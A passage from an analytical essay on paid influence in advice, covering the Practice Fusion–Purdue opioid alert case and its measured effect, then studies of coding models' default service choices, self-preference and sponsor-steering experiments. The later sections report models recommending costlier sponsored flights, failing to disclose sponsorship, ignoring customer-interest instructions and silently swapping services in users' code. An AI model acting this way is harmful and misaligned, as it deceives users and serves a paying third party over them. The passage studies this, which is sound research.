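In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Prosecutors filed two felony charges related to the Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids payments for recommending goods that a federal health program may pay for, but deferred prosecution for three years on condition that the company kept to the terms. The settlement papers call the sponsor "Pharma Co. X". The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) cited a Reuters report that the sponsor was Purdue, and the Department of Justice later named Purdue as the payer in a criminal charge against that company.

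The $145 million covered more than one alert. It consisted of a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of the $959,700 in the contract, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. Some of the civil claims were about Practice Fusion's federal certification, which the government said the company had obtained by misrepresenting what its software could do. Others were about thirteen more alerts that drug companies had sponsored. The government alleged that sponsors had helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts and the criteria for showing them, and had sometimes drafted the wording. Practice Fusion admitted only the conduct in the criminal case, so the claims about the thirteen other alerts remain allegations.

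The company did not come forward voluntarily. According to the agreement, which its parent company Allscripts (2020) filed with securities regulators, Practice Fusion repeatedly told investigators it had found nothing troubling. It began to cooperate in spring 2019, after prosecutors said they were ready to bring charges. It also removed every alert that a drug company had paid for.

The settlement let Practice Fusion use sponsored alerts only if an independent organisation reviewed and approved each one first. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020), the reviewers had to bring in medical experts with no financial ties to the sponsor and make sure the alerts were "commercially neutral". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) set penalties of $15,000 a day for breaches and required the company to keep every version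 of its code that it had relied on for certification or other government testing. Practice Fusion also had to publish the contracts, presentations and emails behind the case on a website, which was announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion, Inc.’s Resolution*.

Practice Fusion chose the candidates for the oversight role, subject to the prosecutors' approval, and paid the organisation's bills. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*, prosecutors alleged that the company had denied the overseer adequate access to information and witnesses, and had not replaced it after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied any breach, but in March 2022 it agreed to a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension.

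### Practice Fusion's doctors and their neighbours

Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alert prescribed more extended-release opioids than those who did not. That comparison has the same flaw as comparing paid with unpaid doctors, because a doctor who treats more patients in pain will see more pain alerts. *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) makes a better comparison. From 2011 the federal government paid doctors to use certified records software, and it published which product each doctor used. Li and Zhou compared 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion with about 52,000 physicians in the same areas and specialties who used other companies' software. They excluded from the control group the customers of four vendors that had committed other violations in the incentive program.

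The doctors in the treatment group had adopted Practice Fusion by 2015, before the alert existed, and very few doctors changed software in any year. The alert also went to everyone on the system, so Purdue did not need to pick out doctors who seemed likely to prescribe more. This avoids most of the targeting problem in research on drug-company lunches.

Li and Zhou used Medicare prescription data from 2013 to 2021. The table shows the average number of claims for long-acting opioids per doctor per year, where a claim is one filled prescription.

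| Period | Practice Fusion doctors | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alert | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 2016–2018, alert introduced | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2019–2021, alert removed | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Opioid prescribing was falling everywhere, under pressure from regulators and the public. Between the first two periods, it fell by 2.5 claims among Practice Fusion's doctors and by 3.6 in the control group, a difference-in-differences of 1.1 claims. Between the first and last periods, the difference-in-differences was 2.1 claims. On these figures, the alert slowed the decline in prescribing.

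In their full estimates, Li and Zhou also include a fixed effect for each doctor, compare doctors in the same area and year, and adjust for patients' age, sex, race, health and poverty. They found that Practice Fusion's doctors had 5.9 percent more claims for long-acting opioids than the control group in 2016–2018, or about 0.8 extra claims per doctor per year, and 11.6 percent more in 2019–2021. These doctors did not prescribe more short-acting opioids, antibiotics or antipsychotics than the control group, so the increase was not simply a rise in overall prescribing.

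The effect was larger after the alert had gone because the gap between the groups widened each year while the alert ran and then levelled off. The 5.9 percent averages the years when the gap was growing, while the 11.6 percent is closer to the level it reached. The alert was still running in early 2019, so the division between the periods is slightly inexact, but the gap lasted through 2021. By contrast, Carey, Lieber and Miller found that the increase in patients after a first payment had begun to fade after about nine months.

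The main weakness is that the study has only three years of data from before the alert, too few to be confident that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths. Li and Zhou found that their result stays significant at the 95 percent level even if the groups drifted apart each year by up to three quarters of the largest yearly drift before the alert, but only at the 90 percent level if they drifted by the full amount. All the treated doctors also used one company's software, so any other change that affected only its customers would be counted as an effect of the alert. Such a change is less likely because prescribing of other drugs did not rise. The evidence that the alert had an effect is quite strong, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

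### The possibility that addicted patients kept asking

Opioids can make patients dependent, so a patient who started on OxyContin in 2017 might still have been asking for it in 2020. In that case, the lasting change would be in the patient rather than in the doctor's judgement. The Medicare data give only yearly totals for each doctor, so Li and Zhou could not follow individual patients and had to test this explanation indirectly.

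The supply per patient didn't change detectably, though it should have risen if existing patients had been demanding more. The number of patients on long-acting opioids was 2.8 percent higher while the alert ran and 4.3 percent higher afterwards. Li and Zhou conclude that doctors were prescribing to new patients. That is plausible, but the later number would also stay high if patients who started during the alert never stopped.

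Doctors who moved provide a better test, because most of their patients stay behind. The lasting effect was 13.9 percent among doctors who moved to a new city after 2019 and 15.3 percent among those who changed their main workplace. The estimate for new cities comes from a much smaller group and is significant only at the 90 percent level. The estimate was larger still for doctors who moved to another state, where they normally need a new licence and can't easily keep their old patients, but it comes from an even smaller sample. The exact sizes of these effects are unreliable, but the effect should have shrunk after a move if returning patients were the whole explanation.

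Li and Zhou also used insurance claims for 43 million privately insured people, which show whether a patient had taken Purdue's products before. After 2016, spending on these products rose more in areas with more Practice Fusion doctors, including spending on first-time users. The rise was larger among patients with no recent diagnosis of chronic pain than among those with one. But the claims don't identify the prescribing doctor, and the area estimates look too large for the alert alone to explain. An area with one standard deviation more Practice Fusion doctors than average had about 20 percent higher spending on Purdue's products in 2019–2021, although most doctors there would never have seen the alert, so these areas probably differed in some other way too. Such differences could also explain Li and Zhou's finding that areas with more Practice Fusion doctors had more Medicare patients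 in treatment for opioid addiction, which they present only as a correlation.

Repeat demand probably explains some of the persistence. The results for movers and first-time users make it unlikely to explain all of it.

### How much of the effect came from changed habits

An alert can influence the prescription a doctor is about to write, and it can also gradually change what the doctor regards as normal treatment. Li and Zhou tried to separate these two effects during the years when the alert was running. In their model, the effect on a doctor is

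- τ₀ in 2016,
- τ₀ + τ₁ in 2017,
- τ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ in 2018,

where τ₀ is the direct effect of seeing the alert that year, and τ₁ and τ₂ are what the previous years of exposure add. They estimated these terms with a causal forest, the kind of method that Newham and Valente used for payments, and let them vary with the doctor's characteristics. On the model's predictions, the alert raised long-acting opioids by 0.024 percentage points as a share of all prescriptions. With τ₁ and τ₂ set to zero, the increase was only 0.011 points. Li and Zhou therefore attribute about 54 percent of the effect to changed habits.

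In their model, Li and Zhou count any year-to-year growth in the effect as habit, but some of the growth arose because the alert started in July 2016 and ran for only half of that year. An alert with a constant monthly effect and no influence on habits would have about twice as much effect in 2017 as in 2016, which is roughly the increase they found. In another version they kept τ₁ and removed only τ₂, which reduced the effect by 17 percent. If the increase from 2016 to 2017 came entirely from the longer exposure, the share due to habit would be nearer 17 percent than 54. The effect's persistence after 2019 is better evidence that habits changed, because the alert was gone by then.

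Doctors with little experience of these drugs seem to have responded most. Li and Zhou estimate that, while the alert ran, prescribing rose 18 percent among doctors with no recorded long-acting opioid claims in 2015 and did not rise among those with about three claims. This fits Practice Fusion's plan to reach people who knew little about opioids. The difference may be partly an artefact, because doctors who start at zero can only go up, while heavy prescribers were cutting back everywhere. The published regression shows no separate adjustment for this.

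### State rules and public awareness

During these years many states restricted opioid prescribing. Some limited how many days a prescription could cover, and most created or strengthened databases of patients' past prescriptions for doctors to check. In states with supply limits, the effect was 5.7 percent while the alert ran and 9.2 percent afterwards. In states that had comprehensive databases by 2021, the figures were 8.6 and 13.6 percent. Neither policy clearly reduced the effect. The supply limits mostly applied to acute pain and made exceptions for chronic pain, and a doctor who had checked the database could still decide the drug was necessary. The rules may well have reduced opioid prescribing overall, but Li and Zhou compared doctors in the same area, so their results show only that the rules did not eliminate the difference between Practice Fusion's doctors and others nearby.

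Awareness of the settlement looks more promising. Li and Zhou divided states by how often people searched Google for "Practice Fusion" in 2020 and 2021. The lasting effect was 22.3 percent in states with less search interest and 8.8 percent in states with more. Doctors who knew what had happened may have reconsidered their habits.

This is much weaker evidence than the main result. National searches for the company's name did not rise noticeably when the settlement became public, so many searchers may just have wanted to log in to the software. States with high and low search interest may also differ in other ways, and nobody asked the doctors whether they had heard of the case. Even in the states with more searches, a substantial part of the effect remained.

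Li and Zhou's data on Purdue's gifts are weak evidence that it matters whether doctors know who is paying. Doctors who had received meals or other benefits from Purdue cut their long-acting opioid prescriptions much more than other doctors did after 2019. These doctors knew the source of the gifts, whereas Practice Fusion's users could not have known that of the alert's menu. But Purdue had also stopped its payments by then, and the doctors who had attracted its representatives may have been prescribing more opioids to begin with, so they could cut more.

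### How close the case is to a paid coding assistant

Of the cases with a measured effect, this one comes closest to a paid default in a coding assistant. The sponsor paid the company that controlled the software, and users received the altered advice without knowing about the payment. A single change to the software reached all of them, as it could with a coding assistant. The alert also didn't need to name a product to benefit the sponsor. Similarly, a cloud provider with most of the market for one type of service could gain if an assistant recommended that type of service more often, and a test that counted only brand names would miss it.

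There are good reasons not to apply the 5.9 percent figure directly to software, even as a starting point for a forecast. It concerns one class of drugs at a time when doctors had strong reasons to avoid those drugs. Doctors also have professional duties and years of training. A kickback for a drug can be a crime, but the Anti-Kickback Statute would not cover payment for recommending a database to an ordinary business. Developers may be easier to influence than doctors, or they may be harder to influence because many can test two products side by side.

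A Practice Fusion user still had to choose opioids from a menu of nine options and write the prescription, whereas a coding agent acts on its own choice unless the developer steps in. This could make a paid default more powerful than an alert. Its effects would also persist even if developers formed no new habits, because the sponsor's product would remain in the projects the agent had already built.

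Finally, Li and Zhou compared doctors who saw a sponsored alert with doctors who did not, so their estimate includes any effect an honest reminder about pain would have had. To isolate the sponsor's influence, they would have needed a third group of doctors whose software showed a pain alert that no drug company had helped to write.

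## Tests of which services and libraries code models choose unprompted

To measure how a sponsor changes a coding model's choices, a tester first needs to know what the model chooses without one. Several research groups have tried to measure this by sending a model many requests that need an outside service or library but name none, then counting which ones appear in the code. The counts are very lopsided, but it is harder to determine why.

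### How concentrated the choices are

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, ran the largest of these tests, on seven models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the figures describe the models of 2024, not current ones. The researchers collected 30 kinds of task, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting, and found at least five suitable services for each. From these they built 17,014 prompts. Some were requests for new code, and the rest were requests to change supplied code that already used a service, for instance by fixing a bug. Repeated runs produced 591,083 valid responses, of which only 20,026 were new code.

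For the new code, Zhang and colleagues measured how unequally each model spread its choices. They used the Gini index, which economists also apply to incomes. For one kind of task, let n be the number of providers and x₁ to xₙ the number of responses that use each of them, in order from the least used to the most used. Then

G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σxᵢ).

The index is 0 if a model uses every provider equally often, and it approaches 1 if the model uses only one of many providers. Suppose a model answers 20 requests for email code and uses four providers 1, 1, 4 and 14 times. The numerator is −3 − 1 + 4 + 42 = 42, the denominator is 4 × 20 = 80, and the index is about 0.53.

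The median index across models and kinds of task was 0.80. The index depends heavily on how many providers are counted, and Zhang and colleagues counted every provider that appeared in any model's responses for that kind of task. If other models had used six more email providers, the list for the model in the example would gain six zeros, and its index would rise to 0.81 although its answers had not changed. A median of 0.80 is therefore compatible with a favourite that gets 70 percent of the choices rather than nearly all of them.

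Among single tasks, speech recognition was the most concentrated, with an average index of 0.91. Google's service appeared in over 78 percent of responses across all models and in 98.6 percent of DeepSeek-V2.5's. Authentication and file storage were the most even, at 0.66 and 0.69. A high index doesn't necessarily mean that a company benefits. In one email task, GPT-4o scored 0.85, but 80 percent of its code used SMTP, the standard protocol for sending mail, which no company owns.

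Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered a service for 15 kinds of task. Most models favoured Amazon in more of these tasks than they favoured Google or Microsoft. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 and Google's own Gemini, which favoured Google in 8 of the 15. No model favoured Microsoft often.

### Services replaced in users' own code

The study began by chance when one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5 fixed the same bug without replacing Dragonfly.

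Zhang and colleagues measured the percentage of responses in which a model replaced the service in the user's code with another provider's, which they called the modification ratio. They counted 11,582 replacements in 571,057 responses, or 2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 3.9 percent, and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 had the lowest, at 1.4 percent. In a test with human participants, 87 percent did not notice the switch and accepted the code.

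Google's services were the most common replacements, at 14.9 percent of cases, and models removed Microsoft's most often. Two findings count against the idea that the models were favouring particular providers. First, replacements were most common when the model had to translate Python into Java or debug broken code, and the rate was only 0.3 percent when it had to add tests or new features. Some replacements were probably unavoidable, because a library that exists only for Python can't be used in Java. Second, Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between the providers that models switched to and the providers they chose for new code, though a general preference should have produced one.

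The researchers then tried to prevent replacements with extra instructions. They used a small set of prompts, about half of which had triggered a replacement before, so the starting rate was about 30 percent instead of 2 percent. An instruction to keep the particular service in the code cut the average rate to 10 percent, and a general instruction not to change services cut it to 20 percent. The rate rose to 44 percent when they asked the model to be fair and objective. It rose by almost the same amount when they asked for a quick answer, so the appeal to fairness may not have caused the increase.

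For new code, only the instruction to write several versions of the program, each with a different service, noticeably lowered the Gini index. It reduced the index by 0.10 on average, but the developer then pays to generate five programs and still has to choose one.

### Libraries and programming languages

Many of the most lopsided choices involve free software that no company sells. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, most of them from 2024, on 525 Python tasks whose descriptions named none of the libraries in the reference solution. The prompts required an outside library but did not specify which one. Every model's three most-used libraries were NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, long-established tools for calculation, data tables and charts.

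Twist and colleagues found that the models often used NumPy where the task didn't need it, departing from the reference solution in up to 45 percent of cases. The instruction to use a library could have encouraged needless imports, although prompts with weaker wording led to similar choices. The researchers also argue that the models' choices lacked diversity, because each model used only 32 to 39 libraries when thousands are in wide use. This is less convincing, because the reference solutions for the same tasks used just 34.

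The models seldom chose newer libraries. Polars, released in 2020 as a rival to pandas, was gaining stars on the code-hosting site GitHub twice as fast as pandas, but no model used it. For a web server, 88 percent of responses used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9 percent used FastAPI, from 2018. The models differed, though, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask, by 48 percent to 39. Stars measure interest rather than quality, so these figures don't prove that the models chose worse tools.

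When the request named no programming language, the models used Python for 90 to 97 percent of ordinary coding problems. Twist and colleagues also asked for five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Each model wrote each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors, never appeared.

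The researchers also asked each model to rank the best languages for these projects. A model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A developer who asks a model for advice may therefore end up with a different language than one who asks it for code.

Requests from real users seem to produce more variety than benchmarks do. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined ChatGPT conversations in which the user didn't name a language. Python was again the most common language but made up only a little over a third of the code. Bash, C++, HTML and JavaScript followed. People also ask for web pages and shell scripts, which Python can't replace.

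An assistant also has to decide whether to use an outside library or write the function itself. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) is a published plan for testing this choice in Claude Code and Codex, with nine hypotheses fixed in advance. The agents will work on five projects, including a web server and a message broker, in Python and JavaScript, and will be free at each stage to import a library or build the feature from scratch. The researchers will vary the agents' instructions, for example by adding a project file with a preference for existing libraries, or one with a ban on writing a given function by hand. They will also check whether the agent tells the user about every library it adds.

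Lulla and Zhang will report a systematic preference if, at a majority of decision points, one library gets more than half of the choices and the same library leads for both agents and in both programming languages. The language condition may be hard to meet, since Python and JavaScript mostly have different libraries. Lulla and Zhang do not treat an equal split among libraries as neutral, because the candidates are rarely equally suitable. The same objection applies to the Gini index, which treats any departure from equal shares as inequality. The study's results do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

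### Popular tools are more likely to work

The innocent explanation for these choices is that models pick what is popular, well documented and likely to work. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the last of these. They gave five models 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a programming-exercise site, in each of nine languages, and submitted the first answer to the site's automatic judge. The table shows the percentage of problems that three of the models solved.

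| Language | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.8 | 67.9 | 42.0 |
| Java | 79.4 | 68.7 | 45.5 |
| Go | 76.8 | 50.2 | 39.2 |
| Rust | 71.2 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
| Erlang | 24.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Racket | 20.8 | 17.1 | 2.0 |

In Erlang and Racket, two niche languages, most failures were compile errors, meaning the code was not valid in the language. The test itself may account for some of these failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 3,011 Erlang problems, which could reflect a repeated formatting mistake. The models also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a coding agent can read the error message and try again.

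Gu and colleagues allowed retries when they tested frameworks, the ready-made structures on which developers build applications. They used commercial coding tools running Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 to build 17 applications on six combinations of frameworks, and passed error messages back to the tool without advice. Established combinations, such as React with Express, usually worked within three attempts. Svelte with FastAPI and SolidJS with Actix often needed more than five attempts or never worked. Django did well despite having slightly fewer GitHub stars than FastAPI, so the amount of older code available may matter more than current popularity.

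These comparisons can't separate the effect of scarce training examples from that of a language's other difficulties. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) came closer by adding examples for Gleam and MoonBit, two languages so new that models had seen almost no code in them. On hard tasks, four older models solved 59 to 89 percent in Python and Java, 27 to 84 percent in less common languages, and at most 1 percent in Gleam and MoonBit. Further training on the little public code available raised the rate for Gleam and MoonBit to about 15 percent, and it passed 25 percent when the researchers also transferred the ability to follow instructions from a related model. More examples made the models more capable, but the experiment didn't test whether they would then choose these languages unprompted.

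By 2026 the gap in success had narrowed a good deal for the strongest agents, but the gap in cost remained. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 problems in four languages and let them test and correct their code. Success rates varied little by language, except that Google's Gemma did much worse in OCaml, the least common of the four. But the same problem took 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python. (Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge.)

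Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, used Claude Code and Codex to build working chess programs in all 17 languages they tried, including COBOL. A typical program cost about $2 to $30 in a mainstream language and $60 to $480 in a harder one. A few of the agents called an existing chess library instead of writing the program themselves.

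Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, found much wider differences between agents in four deliberately obscure languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7 percent of the problems and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3 percent. In the two most awkward languages, the best agents often wrote a Python program that generated the required code. When the researchers banned this method in Brainfuck, one of those two languages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 of 80 problems, down from 64.

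Reliability is therefore a weaker reason for a strong agent to default to Python than it was in 2024, but cost is still a good one. The agent didn't choose the language in any of these three studies, so they don't show whether the defaults have also changed.

### What popularity explains and what it doesn't

Popularity mostly explains which libraries the models choose. Eight models from several competing companies chose the same three libraries most often, and all three are free, so sponsorship is an unlikely explanation. Popularity also explains why models overlook newer libraries, which appear in less code.

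Python's share of the code that models write is far greater than its share of public code, and Twist and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains this. They suspect that AI companies favour Python when they select training data or fine-tune their models. That may be so, but a model can also exaggerate the proportions in its data. If 40 percent of the examples for some task use one library and no rival has more than 20 percent, a model that always writes the most likely answer will use the leading library every time. The researchers found some support for this in their own results, where models whose default settings allowed less randomness also used fewer libraries.

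If models used popular tools in code because they rated them the most suitable, their recommendations should match their code. The mismatch suggests that popularity affects the code only in a narrow sense, in that models use the tools that are common in similar code even when they recommend something else.

The models' rare use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Amazon 32 percent of the cloud market and Azure 23 percent. In the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was over 30 percent, but Azure's was only 2 percent. If the models tended to exaggerate the leader's advantage, Amazon's share should have been well above its market share, but it wasn't. Market share may be the wrong comparison, because it measures sales, while models learn mainly from code available for training, and large companies keep much of their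 code private. The prompts also asked for Python code that used "open-source services", although Amazon's cloud and Azure are commercial. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause without access to the training data.

Popularity least explains the self-preference that Catal and colleagues measured in May 2026, because it should affect all models alike. They gave 20 kinds of task to ten models from companies with a stake in some cloud or AI service, and to three controls from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0 percent of its responses, compared with an average of 28.2 percent for the controls (32.0, 33.7 and 18.9 percent). That difference of 18.8 percentage points was the largest for any model that simply wrote code on request.

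Six of the ten models had a statistically significant excess in this setting, but results varied, even within one company. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services 4.5 points less often than the controls did, and Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Amazon's 13.8 points less often.

The excess was larger when models worked as agents and built a project of ten files. It rose to 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from a deficit to an excess of 16.3 points. All seven affiliated models that Catal and colleagues tested as agents favoured the companies they were affiliated with. Google's share was 79 percent when Gemini 2.5 Flash worked as an agent, but 43 percent when it wrote the whole project in a single response without an agent's tools. Seeing the plan for all ten files at once, as an agent does, could therefore be part of the reason for the larger excess, but probably not all of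 it.

An early choice also carried over into later files more strongly for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for the controls. Catal and colleagues looked at projects in which Gemini and the controls had all started with Google. In later files with unrelated tasks, Gemini used Google 92 percent of the time and the controls used it 45 percent of the time.

Small details of the prompt could matter as much as who made the model. When an agent's prompt listed several suitable services, four affiliated models together chose their own company's service 67 percent of the time if it came first and 30 percent if it came last. Showing the model documented alternatives did not reliably remove the excess of choices for its own company's service.

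Catal and colleagues also calculated a version of the Gini index for the same models, but it had almost no correlation with the excess (−0.015 for code written on request). A model can therefore concentrate its choices heavily without favouring its maker, and ranking models by Gini index would not help find those that do favour it.

The excess over the controls is good evidence of self-preference, but it doesn't show whether the company intended that preference. Someone who judges motive from the counts alone can also suspect the wrong company. The most lopsided result Zhang and colleagues report, 98.6 percent for Google's speech service, came from DeepSeek, which has no known tie to Google.

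## Experiments that give a model a commercial interest

In 2026 several groups went beyond counting a model's unprompted choices. They gave the model a commercial interest, usually in the system prompt, or changed what a vendor told it. Most tested assistants that sell flights or consumer goods.

### A booking assistant with sponsoring airlines

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt named a few sponsoring airlines and suggested, but did not require, that the model favour their flights. A user then asked for help with a trip, and the model had to recommend one of two flights. According to a replication, *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), the flights had comparable schedules, but the sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. Wu and colleagues drew the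 sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline can't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the models Wu and colleagues highlight, the rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70 percent for Qwen 3 Next, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Rewording the instruction in two ways made no significant difference.

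Every prompt in the main experiment mentioned the sponsors, so these rates do not isolate the effect of sponsorship. The rate without sponsors is probably close to zero, since an assistant has little reason to suggest paying twice as much for a similar schedule, but it could be higher for rich travellers.

The user's message hinted at wealth through details of occupation and circumstances. The models recommended the sponsored flight to privileged users 64 percent of the time and to disadvantaged users 49 percent of the time. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. The travel blog View from the Wing objects, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that richer customers may be more willing to pay for a better airline. The sponsors were drawn at random, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because the sponsored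 flight was always the expensive one and a model could take a high price as a sign of quality.

Having models reason before answering did not reliably protect users. It raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by 17.5 percentage points on average for privileged users and lowered it by 9 points for disadvantaged users, though the margin of error for the decrease was 10.5 points.

In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the model how much commission the site would earn (1, 10 or 20 percent) and how much money the user had (from $400 to $200,000). They then fitted the model's choices to

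P = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ),

where P is the probability of recommending the sponsored flight and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights are cₛ and cₙ, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The coefficient β measures how much the model cares about the extra cost to the user, and γ how much it cares about the site's commission. The intercept α captures a general leaning towards the sponsor. This resembles the adviser in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, who weighs a commission against the customer's interest.

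Most models had a strong general leaning and took some account of the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. The mention of a sponsor seems to have mattered more than the amount. Similarly, a $16 lunch influenced doctors about as much as a more generous gift. Wu and colleagues offer another explanation for part of this pattern, which is that a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time can't recommend it much more often when the commission rises. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the more expensive one 21 percent of the time on average.

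### What the models left out

Wu and colleagues also tested how models respond to users who have already chosen an unsponsored airline and ask only to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81 to 94 percent of trials, depending on the user and the reasoning setting.

The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but they did find serious omissions. When a model brought up the sponsored flight, it left out the price 21 percent of the time on average and failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, yet it failed to disclose the sponsorship in at least 95 percent of cases.

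These rates depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Maier and colleagues found this when they repeated the work on ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and two older OpenAI models. Like Wu and colleagues, they used another language model as a judge. In their first attempt, the judge ran out of tokens before giving a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, although the original results implied about 65 percent. In another early version, the judge counted the word "sponsoring" in a model's private reasoning as disclosure to the user, so the measured rate of undisclosed sponsorship was 3 percent instead of about 96 percent.

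After these corrections, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, with a range from 17 to 81 percent. The general finding therefore holds for other models, but small differences between published rates mean little.

### Whether the models were only following instructions

View from the Wing also argues that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions. The experiment is indeed not evidence that ChatGPT or Claude steers its ordinary users towards sponsors. But the same suggestion produced rates from 28 to 83 percent, so the models differed a good deal in how they weighed it against the user's interest. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini also disregarded instructions that favoured the user. When Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest, both still recommended the sponsored flight, often more than 90 percent of the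 time.

A model's obedience is little reassurance to anyone worried about paid defaults, because a company could sell a place in its assistant's recommendations with only a line in the system prompt and a model that followed it.

Users can counter such a line if they think to do so. When Maier and colleagues added a short request for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent in the open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero in the two OpenAI models. The models could evidently identify the better flight deal.

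### A sponsor's service for a task the model can do

Of the tests by Wu and colleagues, the one on mathematics homework comes closest to a coding agent's choice between building a feature and installing a service. The system prompt encouraged the model to promote the study services Chegg, Photomath and Brainly when the user's benefit required it, and the user asked for help with a problem that current models can nearly always solve. The worst possible response was to withhold the solution and send the user to the sponsor.

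That never happened, and every model tried to solve every problem. Several then added an advertisement. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a sponsor in 47 percent of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25 percent, whereas GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Reasoning made the advertisements more common in several models, raising the rate in Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13 to 74 percent.

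This is less reassuring for software. An advertisement below a solved equation leaves the solution intact. But if a developer asks for a login page, a hosted login service is a legitimate way to provide one, so an agent can complete the task by installing the sponsor's service. The agent has to choose some way to provide the login, so the sponsor only needs it to favor one option, not to withhold any work. Wu and colleagues mention website building as another task of this kind but did not test it.

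Their last experiment shows that a model can refuse a sponsor when the harm is obvious. The user was in financial trouble, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1 percent of trials, and every other model did so in more than 60 percent. A model that refuses to promote payday loans might still promote a slightly overpriced database, because that harm is much less obvious.

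### Advertisements in the material an agent reads

The assistant in the flight experiment worked for the seller, but other researchers tested agents that shop for a buyer and come across a vendor's advertising. *CAVEAT* (2026) used a simulated online shop that placed its preferred products near the top of the search results and labelled them as sponsored. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, bought the best product every time in the ordinary shop but only 63.3 percent of the time when the shop had sponsored slots. In 60 attempts, the agent never bought a particular inferior product, but it bought that product in 48 of 60 attempts when the researchers moved it into a sponsored slot. The product was the same in both cases, so the 80-percentage-point difference directly measures the slot's effect.

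Other shopping agents seem to have reacted the opposite way. The agents tested in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah et al., 2025) avoided products tagged "Sponsored" and favoured those the platform endorsed, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026). The two results are compatible if the tag makes an agent less likely to choose a product and a place at the top of the list makes it more likely. A sponsored slot has both the tag and the high position, and in *CAVEAT* the position apparently mattered more.

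Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, separated some of these influences in a setting closer to coding. Agents often pick their tools from a registry, a public directory where providers describe their own tools. Wang tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. Each model saw a request and two tool listings, and had to call exactly one tool. The two listings differed in only one respect, and each pair appeared in both orders.

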